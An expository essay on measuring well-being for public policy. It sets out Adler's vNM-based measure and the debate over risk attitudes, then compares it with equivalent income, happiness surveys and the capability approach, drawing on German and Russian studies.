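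Economists often avoid this problem by assuming that everyone has the same preferences. Manski (2025), in *What is the General Welfare?*, criticises this practice, citing James Mirrlees's theory of income tax, in which people differ in how much they can earn but not in how they value consumption and leisure. If everyone has the same preferences over lotteries, any vNM utility function for those preferences gives the same comparisons, and nobody has to choose anchors. Manski wants economists to recognise how varied preferences are, including people's concern for how others fare and for whether actions are right in themselves. Adler's measure allows preferences to differ, but it covers only preferences about one's own attributes. He has reason to exclude the others, because satisfying someone's concern for strangers needn't make that person better off.

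### Why include attitudes to risk?

A and B both earn $25,000 and prefer more income to less, differing only in the gambles they would take. If the scale is anchored at incomes of $0 and $100,000, A is twice as well off as B. A's utility is the square root of income, measured here in thousands of dollars. A is therefore indifferent between 25 for certain and an even chance of 0 or 100, since √25 = 5 and half of √100 is also 5. B prefers the gamble because its expected value is 50.

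Marc Fleurbaey, who edited the *Oxford Handbook* with Adler, rejects the use of risk attitudes here. His objection, as Adler and Decancq explain it, is that a history contains no uncertainty. Lia gets a PhD in economics in one possible life and doesn't in another, but neither life contains any uncertainty about whether she gets one. On this view, how she feels about gambles that are not part of her life shouldn't matter. A history then needs only an ordinal preference, and A and B have the same history whenever they have the same income.

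Adler replies that people constantly make choices under uncertainty and want to know which option is better for them, so a theory of well-being has to rank lotteries too. He adds a principle called Welfare Stochastic Indifference: if two lotteries give the same probabilities of the same well-being levels, they are equally good. Ordinal histories then lead to a contradiction:

- At any given income A and B have the same history, so they are equally well off.
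- The gamble therefore offers both of them the same chances of the same well-being levels. By Welfare Stochastic Indifference, it is as good for B as it is for A.
- By Lottery Deference, the gamble is exactly as good for A as a certain 25.
- A certain 25 is as good for A as it is for B.
- So the gamble is exactly as good for B as a certain 25. But B prefers the gamble, so by Lottery Deference it must be better for B.

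Adler keeps the principles about lotteries and gives up ordinal histories. Fleurbaey and Zuber prove a similar impossibility from statewise dominance, an assumption about lotteries that is even harder to reject. This is the assumption that if one person is at least as well off as another however the uncertainty turns out, then that person's prospect is at least as good. A and B would be equally well off if the gamble paid 0 and equally well off if it paid 100, so the gamble must be equally good for both, and the rest of the argument still holds.

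Fleurbaey and Zuber also consider giving up statewise dominance instead, which would let us value each gamble at its certainty equivalent, the sure income that the person finds just as good. Suppose that someone with A's utility function has an even chance of $10,000 or $40,000, while someone with B's has an even chance of $9,000 or $37,000. The certainty equivalents are $22,500 and $23,000, so the first person counts as worse off despite being certain to end up with more money. A government using this measure might pay for a programme that makes people less averse to risk, knowing that the cost will leave every one of them worse off. Fleurbaey and Zuber find this the least appealing way out, and it does seem irrational to adopt a plan knowing that one will regret it whatever happens.

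The deliberator could instead keep ordinal histories and stop deferring to people's risk attitudes. She would give A and B the same utility function and rank gambles by its expected value. If she chose B's function, she would greatly overestimate how good a dangerous gamble is for A. Fleurbaey and Zuber find this disrespectful unless there is reason to distrust A's attitude to risk, but they don't dismiss it. Perhaps A is cautious only because A thinks about threats where B thinks about opportunities, and this difference may have little to do with how well their lives go.

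The remaining option is to let risk attitudes count even when there is no risk. Fleurbaey and Zuber then arrive at the same formula as Adler, with a scale and a constant for each utility function, and they consider this one of the two reasonable solutions. So Fleurbaey is right that Adler's measure has a strange consequence, but his own work with Zuber shows that avoiding it has drawbacks too.

### Caution or diminishing benefit?

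According to Fleurbaey and Zuber, Adler also has a more direct reason for using vNM utility in riskless cases: it reflects diminishing marginal utility. On this reading, A turns down gambles that B would accept because each extra dollar does A less good than the one before.

But A might just dislike risk. In *Welfare vs. Utility*, the economist Dietrich (2022) discusses an objection that Amartya Sen and John Weymark made to Harsanyi. Many functions rank a person's options in the same order as her vNM utility does, and another of them may better measure how much she gains. A's choices fit two explanations equally well. A's well-being may be √*y*/10, with A neutral to risk in well-being, or it may be *y*/100, like B's, with A averse to risk in well-being. In the second case, the rise from 25 to 36 is worth 0.11 to both of them, and the utilitarian has no reason to favour either.

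Adler's principles rule out the second hypothesis. If A's well-being were *y*/100, a guaranteed 25 would be worth 0.25 and the gamble's expected well-being would be 0.5. Under the Bernoulli principle, the deliberator would then have to prefer the gamble on A's behalf, but under Lottery Deference she would have to be indifferent. A deliberator who believes that A is merely cautious must therefore reject one of the two principles.

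Adler and Decancq find the Bernoulli principle intuitively plausible. Harsanyi treated well-being and suitably scaled vNM utility as the same thing, and Dietrich names Broome as perhaps the most influential defender of this view. Dietrich replaces the principle's neutrality to risk in well-being with the weaker assumption that a person's attitude to such risk is constant. For example, if an even chance of 1 or 2 units of well-being is as good as 1.4 for certain, then an even chance of 2 or 3 must be as good as 2.4. Under the Bernoulli principle, the 1.4 would have to be 1.5. The attitude to risk then becomes an unknown, in addition to the zero and the unit.

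In 2014 Adler was less committed to the Bernoulli principle, which he called the Bernoulli premise when describing Harsanyi's theory. One of his two proposals for measuring differences in well-being didn't use it, and had spectators judge the differences directly. The deliberator in his later work also judges differences, but under the Bernoulli principle her judgements must agree with her ranking of lotteries. His earlier caution seems to me better founded, because the argument for including risk attitudes depends on a similar assumption. If A and B can be equally well off at every income while A is warier of risking well-being, then the same prospect of well-being needn't be equally good for both, and Welfare Stochastic Indifference fails. But statewise dominance would then fail too, so this reply to Adler brings back the problem with certainty equivalents.

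### Is risk aversion a burden?

Fleurbaey and Zuber accept Adler's formula as one solution but would choose the factors differently. They point out that his method makes the more risk-averse of two people look better off between the anchors. With anchors at 0 and 100, A scores higher than B at every income in between. Above 100 the order reverses, and at an income of 400, A scores 2 and B scores 4.

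They suggest treating risk aversion as a burden at every income. A risk-averse person who has been lucky would still count as worse off than an equally lucky person who minds risk less. For A and B, one way to do this is to keep the units from the anchors at 0 and 100 and subtract 0.25 from all of A's numbers. A's well-being is then √*y*/10 − 0.25, which equals B's at an income of 25 and is lower at every other income. (Subtracting slightly more would put A behind everywhere.)

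The rise from 25 to 36 is still worth 0.10 to A and 0.11 to B, so a utilitarian's verdict doesn't change. But a prioritarian also needs to know who is worse off. When both earn 36, A has 0.60 and B has 0.36 on Adler's scale, so B has the stronger claim to a further gain of a given size. On the other scale A has 0.35 and B still has 0.36, so A's claim is slightly stronger. Both scales satisfy the Deference, Lottery Deference and Bernoulli principles. To choose between the scales, the deliberator has to decide whether being cautious makes a life worse even when nothing in it is uncertain.

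## How does Adler's measure compare with equivalent income, happiness surveys and capabilities?

*The Oxford Handbook of Well-Being and Public Policy*, edited by Adler and Fleurbaey (2016), has thirty chapters in four parts, on methods of judging policy, the nature of well-being, its measurement, and the difficulties of basing policy on it. The third part is a debate about measurement, in which Fleurbaey argues for equivalent income and Adler for extended preferences. The economist Andrew Clark defends subjective well-being, meaning happiness, life satisfaction and similar mental states as people report them in surveys. Sabina Alkire, a development scholar, presents the capability approach, which looks at what people are able to do and be.

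### Equivalent income

Suppose Vera earns $50,000 a year and has a chronic illness. She would find life just as good if she earned $35,000 and were in perfect health, so her equivalent income is $35,000. Hugo has the same illness and earns $40,000, but the illness bothers him less, and his equivalent income is $38,000. By this measure, he counts as better off than Vera, although he earns less and is no healthier.

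In general, if a person has income *y* and other attributes *b*, her equivalent income is the *y*\* that makes her indifferent between (*y*, *b*) and (*y*\*, *b̃*), where *b̃* is a reference level of the other attributes, such as perfect health. The gap between *y* and *y*\* is the amount she would pay to reach the reference level, which is $15,000 for Vera and $2,000 for Hugo. Equivalent income is measured in money, but each person's own preferences determine how much her health is worth.

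Like Adler's measure, equivalent income assigns a number to every combination of attributes and preferences, so any two people can be compared. Both measures also satisfy the Deference Principle, since a person's number rises exactly when she gets something she prefers. But equivalent income uses only ordinal preferences, so A and B, who earn the same and differ only in their attitudes to risk, have the same equivalent income if both are healthy. Adler's measure can give them different scores.

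Leaving out risk attitudes also means that governments have less to find out about people, but it makes gains harder to compare. An extra $1,000 raises a healthy person's equivalent income by $1,000 whether she earns $10,000 or $200,000, so a utilitarian who added up equivalent incomes wouldn't care which of two healthy people got the money. Adding up the logarithms of equivalent incomes instead would favour the poorer person, and people's ordinal preferences would fit either choice. Adler and Decancq accept that someone can use such numbers to measure gains, but point out that choosing the numbers is then a moral judgement about the size of gains. Adler infers the size of gains from people's attitudes to risk, which requires him to assume the Bernoulli principle.

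### Reference levels and transfers

The ranking of Vera and Hugo depends on using perfect health as the reference level. If the reference level were the illness they both have, their equivalent incomes would be their actual incomes, $50,000 and $40,000, and Vera would count as better off.

Fleurbaey and the economist Erik Schokkaert defend perfect health as the reference level on the grounds that if nobody were ill, we could compare people by income alone. How much each person cares about health matters only once people are ill. For attributes whose best level differs from person to person, such as leisure, Fleurbaey and others have proposed giving each person her own reference level.

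Fleurbaey assumes that any two people in perfect health with the same income are equally well off. Adler's high-low method needs a similar judgement only at its two anchors, which is a weaker assumption. Fleurbaey's assumption is easier to explain to a voter, however.

Money-metric utility, a close relative of equivalent income, is the lowest income at which a person facing fixed reference prices could afford a bundle as good as her own. In 1988 Charles Blackorby and David Donaldson objected that a prioritarian who uses this measure may reject a transfer from a richer person to a poorer one.

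The same can happen with equivalent income. Suppose Petra is healthy and earns $40,000, while Owen is ill and earns $20,000, which he finds as good as $10,000 in perfect health. If the government moves $1,000 from Petra to Owen, her equivalent income falls to $39,000. Owen's illness keeps him from enjoying most of what money buys, so he finds $21,000 with the illness only as good as $10,200 without it. If the prioritarian function is the square root, Petra's value falls by about 2.5 and Owen's rises by about 1.0, so the transfer counts as a loss overall. It would count as a gain under a function that gives enough priority to the worse off, but only absolute priority, as in leximin, guarantees that every transfer from richer to poorer counts as a gain.

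Adler and Decancq describe three conclusions that economists have drawn from this result. Blackorby and Donaldson thought that money metrics were unfit for judging social welfare. Fleurbaey and François Maniquet kept the money metrics and took the result as an argument for absolute priority. More recently, Kristof Bosmans, Decancq and Erwin Ooghe questioned whether we should approve of all such transfers, since some take goods from a rich person who values them greatly and give them to a poor person who hardly cares about them.

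The last reply seems best. A prioritarian always approves a transfer of well-being that narrows the gap between a better-off person and a worse-off one, but not always a similar transfer of income, because people gain different amounts of well-being from income. Adler's measure can lead to the same verdict about Petra and Owen if extra income adds little to Owen's vNM utility while he is ill, so the objection is no reason to prefer Adler's measure.

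### Germany and Russia

Decancq and Neumann (2015), in *Does the choice of well-being measure matter empirically?*, calculated five measures for the same people, using the 2010 round of the German Socio-Economic Panel. These are slides for a chapter of the *Handbook*, and they cover 14,200 people aged 25 or over. (Adler and Decancq describe the sample as about 20,000.) The five measures are income, a weighted index of income, health and employment, life satisfaction, equivalent income, and a version of Adler's vNM measure. For each one, Decancq and Neumann looked at the worst-off 9.2% of the sample:

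| | Everyone | Lowest income | Lowest index | Lowest satisfaction | Lowest equivalent income | Lowest vNM measure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monthly income (€) | 1,705 | 619 | 980 | 1,317 | 1,125 | 1,166 |
| Health (0–100) | 76 | 71 | 59 | 58 | 37 | 37 |
| Unemployed | 6% | 33% | 70% | 17% | 24% | 22% |
| Disabled | 16% | 18% | 32% | 30% | 59% | 57% |
| Life satisfaction (0–10) | 7.0 | 5.8 | 5.4 | 3.0 | 5.2 | 5.4 |

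The two preference-based measures identify mostly the same people as worst off. On both measures, 7.36% of the sample are among the worst off, which is four-fifths of each measure's worst-off group. No other pair of measures overlaps by more than about 5% of the sample, and only 0.87% of people are among the worst off on all five. A government that targeted help by income would miss many of the sick and disabled people who would get priority under either preference-based measure.

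The agreement between those two measures is less impressive than it looks, because Decancq and Neumann based both on the same estimates of people's preferences, taken from a statistical model of life satisfaction. For the vNM measure, they then gave a more sharply curved utility function to people whose willingness to take risks was below the median. The two measures could therefore hardly have differed much on who is worst off.

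Equivalent income and the vNM measure diverge more in Decancq and Schokkaert's *Measuring Social Progress*, which studies whether life in Russia improved between 1995 and 2005. The answer depends on the measure, and Adler and Decancq report substantial differences between these two. One likely reason is that judging whether a society has progressed requires not only a ranking but also weighing some people's gains against other people's losses, and the two approaches measure gains quite differently.

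### Do happiness scores reveal preferences?

Happiness surveys are simpler than Adler's measure, but Adler (2013) argues in *Happiness Surveys and Public Policy* that whether their scores show who is better off depends on what the scores are supposed to measure. If Vera rates her satisfaction with life at 6 out of 10 and Hugo rates his at 7, the scores could be evidence of how far each has got what they prefer, or of how good their experiences are. Adler thinks researchers often switch between these two interpretations without making the distinction clear.

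The scores are flawed as evidence of preferences because people want different things and use the scale differently. If Phyllis gives chocolate ice cream a 7 and Gina gives vanilla a 7, we can't tell which flavour either of them prefers. Even people with the same preferences can give misleading scores. In an example from Adler and Decancq, Anne and Bob agree that Bob's situation is better than Anne's, but Anne reports higher satisfaction because she is an optimist and he is a pessimist.

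There is good evidence that people use scales differently. In a study that Adler cites, Peter Ubel and colleagues asked people to rate their health from 0 to 100. Average ratings were about the same whether 100 stood for "perfect health" or "perfect health for someone your age", but lower when it stood for the perfect health of a 20-year-old. So people seem to have adjusted the plain scale to their age without being told to. Bernard van Praag found that the more people earn, the higher an income has to be before they call it "good". Scores also depend on passing moods. People reported more satisfaction with their lives as a whole after finding a dime on a copying machine.

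Average survey scores can also fall when average utility rises. Suppose that Phyllis and Gina have the same preferences and that their true utilities are 20 and 0 in one year and 15 and 10 in the next. The average rises from 10 to 12.5. But they might report these levels on a survey as 7 and 3 in the first year and 5 and 4 in the second. These scores rank the four situations correctly, yet their average falls from 5 to 4.5.

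Clark has defended the use of happiness scores as evidence of preferences. In a 2008 article that Adler quotes, he, Paul Frijters and Michael Shields discuss the Easterlin paradox, the finding that incomes in many countries have grown a great deal while average happiness has not. They treat the scores as information about utility in the economist's sense, which is what people's choices maximise. They explain the flat trend by supposing that people care about their income relative to other people's and get used to what they have. Their explanation is reasonable, but van Praag's result suggests another. If people raise their standard for a "good" income as they get richer, they may also raise their standard for a life they would rate at 8, so the scores could stay flat while people get more of what they want.

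Statistical methods can remove some of these distortions. In *Happiness, equivalent incomes and respect for individual preferences*, Decancq, Fleurbaey and Schokkaert (2015) reject satisfaction scores as a measure of well-being but use them to estimate people's preferences. They then calculate equivalent incomes from those preferences. Their method assumes that people are more satisfied in situations they prefer, and it requires corrections for personality and other influences on the scores. In their Russian data, the least satisfied people spent more, were healthier and had nicer houses than the people with the lowest equivalent incomes.

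Adler doubts estimates of this kind. He argues that if people answer the question by reporting their mood, no correction will turn their answers into preferences. He would rather use stated-preference surveys, which describe several situations and ask people which they prefer. Respondents don't have to turn a ranking into a number, and the surveys allow preferences to differ from person to person. His doubt also applies to the German comparison, where the figures for his own measure come from life-satisfaction scores.

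Stated-preference surveys have their own problems, some familiar from behavioural economics. People will pay hardly any more to avoid a large risk of death than a small one, and they often demand much more money to give something up than they would pay to get it. Adler replies that if people's preferences are too inconsistent to use, happiness scores can't be evidence of those preferences either. This is right, but it only answers someone who wants to measure preferences, and doesn't rule out the view that governments should care about happiness itself.

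### Is experience all that matters?

The economist Richard Layard holds that a person's well-being consists entirely in the quality of her experiences. If he is right, happiness surveys measure the right thing. People are also fairly reliable about how they feel. But his view implies that two lives that feel the same are equally good, so Adler's Fakespeare, whose plays are junk but whose life feels the same as Shakespeare's, is as well off as Shakespeare. Philosophers disagree about whether to accept this.

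Adler also considers whether people care about anything besides experience. Some evidence comes from a study by Dylan Smith and colleagues, which compared patients with colostomies to former patients whose bowels worked normally again. Current patients were slightly less satisfied with life but reported better moods, though neither difference was statistically significant. Yet on average they would have given up 16% of their lifespan to return to perfect health. They seem to have wanted a healthy body in itself, rather than as a way to feel better. Adler grants that they may instead have overestimated how much happier perfect health would make them.

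The psychologist Daniel Kahneman came to hold a more modest view, that good experiences are one part of well-being, and proposed measuring how people feel from moment to moment separately from everything else. Adler accepts this view but objects that a separate measure doesn't help us judge a policy that makes people happier but less healthy. Measuring feelings separately also means assuming that we can value them without knowing what else is going on in a person's life, when it surely matters whether her joy and sadness fit what she is remembering.

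Adler's solution is to put happiness into the attribute bundle, next to income and health, and ask people how they would trade one for another. Suppose a regulation reduces exposure to a toxin that people fear. Officials could ask people what they would give up to be less anxious, and count this as a benefit in addition to the illnesses prevented. The survey could describe the anxiety in words, so nobody would have to rate it. Adler's method gives happiness as much weight as each person gives it. This won't satisfy Layard, because someone who cares little about being happy would count as well off even while miserable.

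### Capabilities

Amartya Sen developed the capability approach, and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum extended it. It starts from functionings, which are the things a person manages to do or be, such as being well nourished or taking part in community life. Capabilities are a person's opportunities to achieve functionings. Someone who is fasting and someone who is starving may be equally undernourished, but only the person who is fasting has the capability to eat well.

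Nussbaum defends a list of ten central capabilities, including life, bodily health, practical reason, affiliation and play. Her list resembles the objective lists of philosophers such as John Finnis, who counts knowledge, play and religion among the things that make a life go well whether or not the person wants them. In the simplest version of this approach, two people with the same attributes are equally well off whatever they prefer. That breaks the Deference Principle. If Muriel would happily trade some leisure for knowledge, but the official's formula gives leisure more weight, the trade lowers her score.

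In return, the official can hold that someone with more of every good thing is always better off, which deference rules out. But most people have more of some things and less of others, so the official needs weights. Adler and Decancq complain that neither capability scholars nor objective-list theorists have a ready-made theory of how to set them. In practice, statisticians often take simple weighted averages, as in the United Nations' Human Development Index, or let an algorithm choose the weights. The choice can strongly affect who ranks as worst off. The German index gave income a weight of 0.41, health 0.24 and employment 0.35, so losing a job lowered a person's score more than falling from the best possible health to the worst. This helps explain why 70% of the people at the bottom were unemployed.

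A "dashboard" that reports income, health, education and so on separately avoids weights. But it can't show whether the same people are poor, sick and uneducated, and it leaves readers to do the weighing.

Sen and Alkire want public discussion to settle what matters and how much. Weights are value judgements, and there is a good case for making them openly, so that the people they affect can challenge them. Discussion can also change minds, while a survey only records what people already think. Adler and Decancq fit this approach into their framework by having the official adopt a single ranking of attribute bundles, which may come from a democratic process, and score everyone by it. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has a crude version called the Better Life Index, which lets website visitors set weights for eleven attributes. A democratic ranking still has the drawback of being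 one ranking for everyone. If most citizens would accept poorer health for higher pay, Vera's score is based on their view of her illness.

### Preferences adapted to hardship

Capability theorists have a reason not to always defer to Vera's and Hugo's preferences. Sen argued that people who have been deprived for a long time may learn to want little, because wanting more would only make them miserable. Hugo would pay just $2,000 to be healthy, perhaps because the illness doesn't matter much to him, or perhaps because he has stopped imagining life without it. In the second case, equivalent income makes him look better off because he has given up hope, and a prioritarian government will therefore help him less. Adler's measure has the same problem whenever resignation changes someone's preferences over lotteries.

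Adler could launder Hugo's preferences first. If Hugo has forgotten what good health is like, better information might change his mind. But if he is well informed and consistent and still wants little, officials would have to reject his preference because of how he formed it, and the appeal to autonomy does not obviously justify that.

It is also hard to tell adaptation from knowledge. Adler notes that patients usually rate life with their disease higher than healthy people do. They may have lowered their standards, know something that healthy people don't, or use the rating scale differently. The colostomy study gives some reason to think that preferences adapt less than moods, since the patients felt about as good as other people but would still have given up a lot for a cure. Adaptation would then be a bigger problem for happiness surveys than for Adler's measure.

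Decancq, Schokkaert and Blanca Zuluaga have tried to combine the two traditions, in what Adler and Decancq call a preferentialist interpretation of the capability approach. They judge lives by functionings but respect each person's own view of how much these matter, so they don't need a common set of weights. They applied the idea to Colombia, and *Does going beyond income make a difference?* reports that who counted as worst off again depended on the measure. Because their approach defers to people's own views, it again faces the problem of Hugo's resignation.
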